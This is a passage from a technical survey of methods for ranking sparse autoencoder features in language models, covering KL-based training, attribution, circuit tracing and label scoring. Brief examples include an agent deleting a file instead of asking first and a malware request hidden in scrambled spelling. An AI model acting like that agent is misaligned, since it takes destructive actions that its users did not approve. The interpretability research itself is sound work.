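½z² dᵀFd + z dᵀFr

Setting F to twice the identity turns the second expression into z² + 2z(d·r), the feature's contribution to reconstruction. To this approximation, ranking by KL divergence is therefore ranking by reconstruction with each direction reweighted by sensitivity. With the remainder kept, removing a feature with strength 10 and sensitivity 0.001 increases KL divergence by 0.05 nats, while removing one with strength 1 and sensitivity 1 increases it by 0.5 nats. The first feature therefore has a hundred times the reconstruction score of the second but only a tenth of its KL score.

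Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that ordinary SAEs are biased against features that have small activation values but strongly influence the output. They use gradients in training to give the SAE some information about the later layers.

An edit can lower cross-entropy on a single token as well as raise it. If the model's probabilities exactly matched how often each token comes next in a given context, the average rise in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence, and no edit based on the context alone could lower the average loss. Real models only approximate those frequencies, so an edit may lower the average loss.

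In practice, squared error is a decent guide to loss among SAEs of one design. Gao and colleagues found that both the KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy followed a clean power law in squared error as they varied dictionary size with k fixed. This relation can fail when sparsity changes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with about 80 and 160 active features per token. Averaged over layers, the extra features barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the loss with the reconstruction patched in. They apparently reconstructed small components that the model relies on.

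### Training an SAE on the model's output

The case against squared error became a training method in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024). They argued that an ordinary SAE may spend much of its limited capacity on patterns in the data that the model makes little use of. To test this, they froze the language model and trained SAEs with three losses, each including the usual sparsity penalty:

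- The local loss is the squared error at the SAE's own layer.
- The end-to-end loss is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction patched in. It contains no squared error.
- The downstream loss adds to that KL divergence the squared error at every later layer, comparing the patched model's activations with the original ones.

For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they picked three SAEs with similar patched-in losses.

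| Training loss | Firing features per token | Live features | Patched-in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about twice as many firing features as the two new methods to reach the same quality of prediction. With equal numbers of firing features, both new methods had less than 45% of the local SAE's patched-in loss. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference. The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

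Layer 10 illustrates where the savings come from. Braun and colleagues mapped the features of a local and a downstream SAE in two dimensions and found a region with 593 local features and only 2 downstream ones. The features in this region point away from the first principal component, where the massive activations lie. The local SAE reconstructed this component faithfully at every position. The downstream SAE did so only at the first position, where the correlation between original and reconstructed values was 0.996, compared with 0.262 at other positions.

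They then scrambled the component, replacing its value at every position after the first with a value from a different text. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading components. The local SAE had therefore assigned hundreds of features to a region shaped by variation that the model hardly uses. This fits Delisle and Tan's later finding that the component carries almost no information beyond position in GPT-2.

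In other cases, using fewer features loses detail. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE had broader ones. Those distinctions may matter little for predicting the next word, but a person searching for text about violence could want them. However, at equal sparsity, Braun and colleagues found no difference between local and downstream SAEs in how well feature descriptions predicted when the features fired.

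A more serious problem with training only on the output is that the patched model may compute the same predictions differently. With end-to-end SAEs, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with local SAEs, even though the final predictions were about equally good. The features also differed a lot between random seeds, which suggests that many different dictionaries can produce the same output. The downstream loss largely fixed both problems.

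The sensitivity matrix explains this behavior. Errors along insensitive directions barely change the end-to-end loss, so training on that loss hardly constrains them. Errors in an activation's length are one example, because GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them. At layer 6, after the first position, end-to-end reconstructions averaged only 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE and 56% for the downstream one. The rescaling keeps the predictions largely intact, but a short activation also gives the later layers' additions more weight than usual in the running sum. A feature that scores well in such a dictionary may therefore matter to a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

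In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Adam Karvonen tried to get the same benefit with less compute. He trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens, using squared error alone for the first 95% and adding KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. He rescaled the two terms so that their total stayed close to the original loss, which avoided retuning the learning rate. He concluded that the short finetune was enough. Since the SAE starts from an ordinary dictionary and keeps the squared-error term, it should also be less likely to reproduce the model's output through different computations in later layers, although only a comparison of those layers could confirm this.

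### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 small do more damage than random errors of the same size. They should do less if the SAE captured what the model uses and left out harmless noise. Gurnee replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) repeats Gurnee's description of these errors as "pathological".

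Under the quadratic approximation, a random error of length ε raises the loss by an average of ½ε² times the mean sensitivity over all directions. Gurnee's ratios therefore imply that SAE errors lie along directions with roughly two to four times the mean sensitivity, to the extent that the approximation holds for errors of that length.

But the mean over all directions is a weak baseline. Most random directions in a 768-dimensional space point where real activations vary little, so training has put little pressure on the later layers to respond there. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead used random perturbations that follow the covariance of real activations. Against this baseline, the KL divergence from SAE errors was no longer unusually high. Gurnee's measurements still stand, but much of the gap seems to come from the choice of baseline.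 The corrected result still isn't especially good for SAEs, because their errors do about as much damage as random errors with realistic covariance.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that moving an activation along a feature direction from an end-to-end SAE affected the output no more than moving it along one from an ordinary SAE. This limits what Braun and colleagues' results imply about single features, because an end-to-end dictionary can give better predictions as a whole even if its individual directions don't have stronger effects.

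SAE errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper proposes that the part no linear function can predict may be different in kind and may include errors that the SAE itself introduces. If so, the error vector combines information the SAE missed with mistakes it added, and adding it back to the reconstruction restores the information and cancels the mistakes.

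Small changes to a real activation often have little effect on later layers until they reach a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around artificial activations assembled from SAE features. If reconstructions lack them too, a model running on a reconstruction is more sensitive to further edits, and ablating a feature there would exaggerate its importance to the unmodified model. Nobody has shown that missing plateaus explain the damage from SAE errors, but the possibility is a reason to repeat important ablations with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct left in.

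### Reconstructions that improve the model

Patching in a reconstruction normally makes a model perform worse. In two results from 2026, it improved performance instead, so performance is harder to use as a measure of fidelity.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it that reinforcement learning had taught to call software tools. They patched the reconstructions into the tool-using model and checked whether it named a correct tool on 100 test prompts. Its success rate rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. All 48 crosscoders improved it, by 7 to 64 percentage points.

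The size of the improvement had almost no correlation with squared error (0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.36). Noise in the test would not have hidden a strong correlation. With 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the observed one was 9.7, so chance explains roughly a quarter of the variance.

The weak correlation is good evidence that squared error doesn't predict how a reconstruction affects a particular skill, but it is poor evidence about which crosscoders are faithful, because a faithful one would have left the success rate at 19%. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features filters out noise. Another possible explanation is that the reconstructions push activations toward patterns typical of tool calls, since half of the crosscoders' training samples were tool-use examples. This would better explain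 why the untrained base model's success rate also rose, from 0% to 6.8%, though both effects may contribute.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE that can work on a different layer for each token. It uses a gradient estimate to find the layer whose activation contributes most to predicting the next token, then patches in the reconstruction at that layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss fell 0.20 nats below that of the unmodified model, for a loss recovered of 1.03. The table compares it with an ordinary TopK SAE that also uses 64 features per token. The KL values are presumably sums, since they are too large to be per-token averages.

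| SAE | Change in cross-entropy | KL divergence | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | not reported |

The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could leak the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by using the model's own top prediction to choose the layer instead, and the loss still fell by 0.21. When they applied the same selection rule to ordinary SAEs, one trained for each layer, the loss rose by 0.08, so the selection alone doesn't produce the drop in loss.

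They also split the tokens by whether the model's top prediction was right. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens it had predicted correctly and rose by 0.14 on the rest. The reconstruction thus makes the model more confident in its first choice, which lowers the average loss because that choice is right often enough. This could happen only if the model's original probabilities were inaccurate on this text. A likely reason is that all four models in the study were instruction-tuned chat models, while the text was ordinary web pages. In one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loss fell by 1.15 nats, which suggests that the original model predicted this text quite badly.

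Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE discarding parts of the activation perpendicular to the gradient of the correct prediction. Adding the perpendicular part of the remainder back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33, while adding the parallel part lowered it by 0.11, which supports their account of which component is responsible. But a perpendicular change has no first-order effect on the loss, so the rise must come from curvature. The discarded component therefore has a large effect on what the model predicts.

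Cross-entropy is a flawed measure of faithfulness because an unfaithful reconstruction can score better than a faithful one. A faithful copy has a loss recovered of exactly 1, so ScopeSAE's 1.03 means that it changes the model's behavior in a way that happens to improve the loss. Fine-tuning only the decoder on KL divergence cut the divergence from the original model's predictions by 80%, but made the cross-entropy worse. The fine-tuned version is therefore the better choice for explaining Llama, even though the earlier version predicts better.

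If a feature makes the model confidently wrong, ablating it can lower the cross-entropy. This puts the feature at the bottom of a ranking by loss, even though it may cause an error that a researcher wants to understand. Scoring the feature by the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after ablation gives it a positive score instead.

### Rare behaviors in an average

The main problem with this criterion is that averaging over general text favors frequent features, as it does in the reconstruction score, and switching to KL divergence doesn't fix this. If effects on later tokens are ignored, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 and has an effect of 5 nats each time gets a score of 0.00005. A punctuation feature that fires on 5% of tokens and has an effect of 0.01 nats gets 0.0005, ten times as much. Yet a change of 5 nats can turn a near-certain word into an unlikely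 one, while a change of 0.01 nats would be unnoticeable in the model's writing.

The average affects training as well as ranking. If a dictionary lacked the rare feature, its patched-in loss would rise by about 0.00005 nats, or 1/2,900 of the 0.145 nats that Braun and colleagues' local SAE already added. Training on the output would therefore do very little to make the SAE learn the feature. Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that helps explain the network's behavior "on the training distribution", so their definition itself gives rare behavior little weight.

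Rare features are also hard to measure. The evaluation used 500 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens. The rare feature would fire on about five tokens, too few for a reliable estimate. Some behaviors wouldn't appear at all. A model that misuses its tools while working as an agent may never do anything comparable while predicting web pages, and the features responsible could then score exactly zero.

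Selecting training data by average loss can favor samples that cover fewer unusual activations. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. At the same budget, random sampling kept the loss recovered closer to that of the full-data SAE, probably because it preserves how often each kind of activation occurs. The diverse samples gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons.

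Measuring the loss on transcripts of a behavior means the features involved in it fire more often, but the loss is still averaged over every token. Suppose a feature fires once in a 2,000-token transcript, when the model decides to delete a file, and removing the feature raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. Its score is 0.0025. A formatting feature that fires on 10% of the tokens, and whose removal raises the loss on each of them by 0.1 nats, scores 0.01, so it ranks higher even in transcripts chosen because they contain the deletion.

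## Ranking by causal influence on a chosen output

Scoring features only by their effect on the file deletion avoids averaging over tokens where they have no effect. To do this, a researcher must be able to express the deletion as a number and find prompts on which it happens.

### Choosing the output and the prompts

For a choice between two words, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for one next token minus its score for another. This equals the difference between their log probabilities. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare "is" and "are" after "The teacher". For a longer response, the natural choice is the log probability of the completion, summed over its tokens.

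Some behaviors, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can take many forms, so researchers often have a language model grade sampled responses. These grades have no usable gradient, which rules out the fastest way of scoring features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore select features by their estimated effect on the log probability of particular completions, then steer with those features and grade the new responses.

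The ranking depends on the output chosen. A feature that makes the model expect a verb may raise the logits of "is" and "are" equally. It would score zero on the difference between those logits but could rank near the top by the log probability of "is". This problem is larger for whole completions, since many features support fluent English in general. Dupre la Tour and Mossing reduce it by sampling two completions of the same prompt, one with the misbehavior and one without, and taking the difference between each feature's scores on the two. They also recommend using completions the model itself produced, because the aim is to find what caused the model to write them.

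The choice of prompts matters as much. If each feature's reference value is its strength on "The teachers", a feature for school vocabulary gets no credit for "is" because it fires equally on both prompts. With zero as the reference, it might get some, because that comparison covers everything the model needs to produce the verb, not just grammatical number.

Scores also need to be averaged over prompts. Suppose a feature raises the output by 2 on half of them and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 2. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging so that opposite effects don't cancel. This is better for finding everything a behavior depends on, but the signed average is more useful for steering the behavior in one direction.

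### Exact ablation and its first-order estimate

Let y be the chosen output, x the activation, d the feature's direction, z its strength and z₀ its reference value. With the remainder kept, the exact ablation effect on one token is

effect = y(x) − y(x − (z − z₀)d)

A positive effect means that the feature supported the output. For example, if the logit difference between "is" and "are" after "The teacher" falls from 3 to 1 when a singular-noun feature is set to its strength on "The teachers", the feature's effect is 2.

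Measuring each effect requires another run of the later layers. If 64 features fire on each of 1,000 tokens, measuring all their effects takes 64,000 runs for one prompt and one layer. Testing individual neurons takes even more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind.

Attribution replaces these runs with a slope. Let g be the gradient of y, which gives the rate at which y changes with each number in the activation. Its rate of change along the feature is g·d. For a small edit,

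y(x − (z − z₀)d) ≈ y(x) − (g·d)(z − z₀)

and substituting this into the definition of the effect gives

attribution = (g·d)(z − z₀)

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the feature, and the second is how far the feature is from its reference value. One backward pass computes g for every layer and token, so scoring every feature takes only that pass and a forward pass on each of the two prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million features, for which exact ablation would take far too much compute. They simplify further by replacing z with the projection of the activation onto d, and z₀ with the average of that projection over many prompts.

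The estimate ignores curvature, so its error grows roughly with the square of the edit's size. It can't rank features by their effect on KL divergence from the original predictions, because that divergence has zero slope at the unedited activation and every attribution would be zero. The chosen output needs a nonzero slope there.

Flat gradients cause large errors too. Suppose the probability of a word is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a feature's strength. At z = 6 the probability is 0.998, and zeroing the feature would reduce it to 0.5, an effect of 0.498. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the attribution is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, about one thirtieth of the true effect. Using the log-odds as the output would remove the error in this example, because the log-odds equal z.

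Choosing a different output doesn't help when the flat region is inside the model. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small edits hardly change that weight, though a large edit might. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the computation that follows.

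They also found errors when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.05. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time and average the absolute estimates.

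Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the slope at several points between z₀ and z. With enough points, the answer for a single feature is exact, because adding up a curve's slope recovers its total rise. With ten points, the number Marks and colleagues use, the S-shaped example gives 0.57, which is somewhat too high but far closer than 0.015. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that ordinary attribution was accurate for most SAE features and remainders but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were significantly better.

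A common compromise is to rank features by attribution and then ablate the top candidates exactly. This removes features whose attribution was too high but doesn't find those that attribution missed. To check for missed features, Kramár and colleagues replace random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound the size of any overlooked effect.

Even the plain estimate identifies influential features much better than ranking by strength does. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and zeroed ten features for each. When they chose the features with the greatest average strength, 91.8% of the answers still matched exactly, compared with 51.2% when they chose features by strength multiplied by gradient.

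### What a feature could do, what it did, and what a given dose does

Suppose the output is the log-odds that an agent deletes a file instead of asking first. An "urgency" feature has a strength of 0 on this prompt. Each unit of it would add 2 to the log-odds until its strength reached 2, after which further increases would have no effect. A "cleanup" feature has a strength of 6, and each unit adds 0.5 with no upper limit. The reference value for both features is 0.

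| Feature | Strength | Gradient | Attribution | Steering by +2 | Steering by +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0 | 2 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Cleanup | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | +1 | +5 |

The urgency feature ranks first by gradient, which measures how much a small change in a feature could affect the output. The cleanup feature ranks first by attribution, and urgency scores zero, because attribution measures what each feature did on this prompt. Under steering, the order depends on the steering strength, with urgency having the larger effect at +2 and cleanup at +10.

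The cleanup feature is the better starting point for explaining why the agent deleted this file, while the urgency feature matters more for finding out what might make it delete files in other situations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make a similar distinction, recommending gradients for finding features that can steer a model toward a completion and attribution for finding those that caused it. Neither method gives the effect of steering a feature strongly, which has to be measured.

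### Influence that passes through other features

An early feature may affect the output only by activating later features. Its attribution includes these indirect effects, because the gradient passes through all the later layers, but only as a total. To separate them, researchers build circuits, which are networks of features and the connections between them.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature at each token position as a node and kept the nodes whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold. They used a similar estimate for connections, measuring how much of one node's effect passed through another.

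They then tested a circuit C by setting every node outside it to its average value:

faithfulness = (y(C) − y(∅)) ÷ (y(M) − y(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average output. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it.

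That comparison is biased in favor of the features because some of the nodes are remainders, which held 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues included each remainder as a node that could be scored and ablated like a feature, but a remainder is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual-stream remainders severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform.

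Circuits small enough to read may also leave out much of the behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes. Some features detected the subject's number and others carried it past the end of the clause to the verb, so the structure was understandable, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

Connections between SAE features are hard to trace because MLP blocks lie between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that a feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input using sparse features, which replace the neurons.

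In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph whose nodes are the firing features, input tokens, remainders and possible outputs. They held the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, which made the connections between features linear. Each connection's weight is the source feature's strength times a fixed number, and the weights arriving at a feature add up to its total input before the firing threshold.

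The ranking uses the absolute values of the weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of the rescaled weights along it, and a feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from a "say Paris" feature, 10% directly from a "France" feature and 30% from a remainder. If "say Paris" gets 80% of its own input from "France", the influence of "France" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. If only direct connections counted, "France" would score 0.1 and rank below the remainder, which scores 0.3.

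Absolute values create a problem when paths have opposite effects. A feature that raises an output by one path and lowers it equally by another gets a high influence score, although ablating it might change nothing. The score identifies features involved in the computation, not necessarily those whose removal would alter the result.

Remainders in these graphs have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so any path traced backward stops at a remainder. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the rest began in remainders. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the figure was 37%. Tracing can fail most in the cases that matter most for safety. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were remainders, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't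 trace where the refusal came from.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph also omits how the model chooses where to attend. For example, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step depended on where the model attended.

The graphs leave out inactive features by default, though a feature's inactivity can explain the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and it may make up an answer when they are suppressed by mistake. Comparing a familiar name with an invented one returns these features to the ranking, because an inactive feature can still be far from its reference value.

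Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. For effects on the output, influence was a better predictor than direct connections or strength. But when they compared the effects of edits in the simplified model and the real one, the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore good for choosing which features to test, but long chains of influence need checking by ablation.

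### Redundant features

Ablating one feature at a time gives misleading results when features can substitute for each other. Suppose two features, A and B, both have strength 5. In one model, the output is the sum of their strengths capped at 5, so removing either feature alone changes nothing. In another, the output is the amount by which their sum exceeds 5, so removing either one reduces the output from 5 to 0.

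| Model | Drop after removing A | Drop after removing B | Drop after removing both | Rise after adding A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both are needed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the first model, ablating one feature at a time makes both look unimportant. Attribution also gives both a score of zero, because the output is at its cap, where the gradient is zero. In the second model, the effects of ablating each feature separately add up to twice the effect of ablating both together. Adding a feature to a prompt where both are absent reveals the redundancy in the first model but makes A look useless in the second.

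Integrated gradients can split the effect between the two features if both increase together from zero to their actual strengths. The output then rises during half of the path, and each feature scores 2.5 in either model. The scores add up to the joint effect of 5 but no longer predict the effect of removing one feature.

In real models, Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to a result in parallel. They warn that counting only mechanisms necessary for the result would exclude some important ones. They add that components inactive before an ablation could partly compensate for it.

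Testing every pair among 1,000 features takes 499,500 ablations, so researchers usually remove a larger group. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for a task in which Gemma-2-2B looks up a label defined earlier in the prompt. Among examples the model had answered correctly, removing nine features that fired on nearly all of them reduced accuracy to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. The first nine matter as a group, but this doesn't show that the task needs each of them.

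### When separate effects don't add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of single features predict the effects of combinations. On each prompt they took the 16 strongest features, removed 384 random subsets of them, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. They then fitted a model that adds up a fixed effect for each feature present.

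The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance, across subsets of features, that the best additive model leaves unexplained. For example, if either of two features alone is enough to produce the full output of 5, the four possible subsets give outputs of 0, 5, 5 and 5. The best additive model adds 2.5 for each feature to a baseline of 1.25, so it predicts 1.25, 3.75, 3.75 and 6.25. Its mean squared error is 1.56 and the variance of the outputs is 4.69, so the residual is one third.

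Real features were usually closer to additive than this. Across three models and six behaviors, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. The additive model also ordered unseen subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and measured outputs. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996, so modeling pairs improves predictions little for ablations of this kind.

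These results are for fairly late layers, where features have less remaining computation in which to interact. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the median residual on a factual-recall task was 0.27, compared with 0.055 at layer 24. Removing half of each feature's contribution instead of all of it also lowered the residual in eight of nine cases.

Steering effects were much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each with a fixed strength, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured results. Adding terms for pairs of directions reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. A team that picks several features by their individual steering effects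 could therefore easily miss the best combination.

The pairwise model improved the correlation in ten of the 14 subjects. It rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Overfitting probably explains some of the declines, because each subject had only 100 questions and the pairwise model has 137 coefficients to fit, against 17 for the additive model.

Reconstruction quality didn't predict where the additive model would fail. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, measuring the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on each prompt and how often the additive model got the direction of a combined effect wrong. Across three behaviors, the correlation of this error rate with FVU was between −0.11 and −0.01, while its correlation with the additivity residual was between 0.27 and 0.43. Some correlation with the residual is expected, since both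 measure failures of the same model. The weak correlation with FVU is more informative, because it means a more accurate reconstruction doesn't make combined effects easier to predict.

The learned directions have an advantage that reconstruction error can't measure. When Ma and colleagues rotated the selected features within the space they span, keeping their total contribution the same, the median residual rose in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.022 to 0.12.

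### Agreement among attribution methods

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide credit among interacting features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. In both versions of the two-feature example, each feature gets 2.5. SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating these values.

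In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 small. They trained a small neural network to classify movie reviews as positive or negative from 116 SAE features. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, then steered GPT-2 with each feature and measured the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

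The three methods agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80). Their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20, and the last was not significant after correction for multiple tests. No method predicted the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features a model uses.

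However, the scores explained the classifier, while the interventions tested GPT-2. If the classifier relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", even a perfect explanation of the classifier would fail the test. The result is strong evidence against treating an explanation of a classifier as an explanation of the language model. It is much weaker evidence against attributions computed from the language model's own gradients, which Marks and colleagues found to be mostly accurate.

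Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. After they added an emotional clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed in strength above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After they deleted the one emotional word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that they scored the edited sentence, where the features for the missing word would have been inactive and close to their reference values. A missing safeguard could go undetected for the same reason, unless the reference comes from a prompt where the safeguard is active.

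### The same feature in different contexts

A feature's direction in activation space is fixed, but later layers can turn the same edit into different outputs. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded how the logits changed across the whole vocabulary. They tested whether each feature's effects pointed in a consistent direction.

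Only 25 of the 10,632 features that help determine which country the model assigns to a city had a single consistent direction. About 19% had effects confined to a few dimensions, and most of the others fitted no simple pattern. The study also covered 239 selections of features that fired reliably when the model copied words, looked up labels, applied rules or translated, and only three of these had a consistent direction.

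Defining the output relative to each prompt can make a ranking more stable. For example, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect on the logit of "apple" would vary widely across prompts, while its effect on the logit of the correct answer might be steady.

A feature can also have a consistent effect on the chosen output even when its effects across the vocabulary vary. Suppose removing a feature changes the logits of two tokens by (2, 5) in one context and (2, −5) in another. The cosine between these changes is −0.72, so their directions are largely opposed, but the first token's logit changes by 2 both times. Hoang and colleagues' result is thus compatible with a stable ranking for one carefully chosen output. It is a bigger problem for steering, where an intervention that reliably raises the intended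 word's logit may have different side effects in each context.

The proportions depend on the cutoffs for calling a pattern consistent, and the study covers one layer of one small model. Its interpretation of the features depends less on those cutoffs. A "copy the earlier word" feature can have a clear description and a large causal effect without favoring any particular word.

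## Ranking by how meaningful a feature looks to people

Many researchers choose features by reading the texts that make them fire and keeping the ones that make sense. This mixes three judgments, and a feature can pass one while failing another:

- The feature is easy to describe, because the texts where it fires strongly have something obvious in common.
- The description is accurate, so it predicts where else the feature fires.
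- The subject seems important or alarming.

A feature labeled "deception" would interest more people than one that fires on the word "the", though the second is easy to describe accurately. The "deception" feature might fire most strongly on lies, but if most of its weaker firings were on magic tricks and football feints, the label would be inaccurate. Even if the label were accurate, the model might use the feature only to follow the plot of a spy novel, so the label wouldn't be evidence that the model deceives anyone.

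### From top examples to a label score

Researchers judge whether a feature is easy to describe by running the model over a large body of text and reading the passages where the feature is strongest, or having a language model read them. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rubric and the top passages for 100 features from each SAE, and asked for a description, a type of trigger and a score. They checked its answers against those of human annotators. Such ratings measure how coherent the top passages look, but don't test the description on other text.

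A label score adds that test. The version that Korznikov and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Collect up to 15 passages where the feature fires most strongly.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4o-mini) write a short description of what they share, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test passages: 50 where the feature fires, at various strengths, and 50 random ones where it doesn't.
4. Give the description and the test passages to a separate copy of the model, which predicts where the feature fires.
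5. Take the share of correct predictions as the score. Guessing would give 0.5.

This yes-or-no test on whole passages, called detection, developed from a 2023 OpenAI method called simulation, in which a language model predicts the feature's strength on every token and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and open-source models together cut the cost about 150-fold. In a third test, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the question is whether they fit the description. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the description is the tight end position in American football, so marking "tight end" is correct and marking "about" and "men" is not.

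A description can score well and still be much too broad, because the feature fires on half of the test passages in step 3, far more than in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires only on French contracts, in one passage out of 1,000, but is labeled "legal text". If the predictions are 90% right on both halves of the test, the score is 0.9. At that accuracy, among 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would pick out 90 of the 100 where the feature fires and 9,990 where it doesn't, so the feature would fire on fewer than 1% of the passages picked out.

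### What top examples leave out

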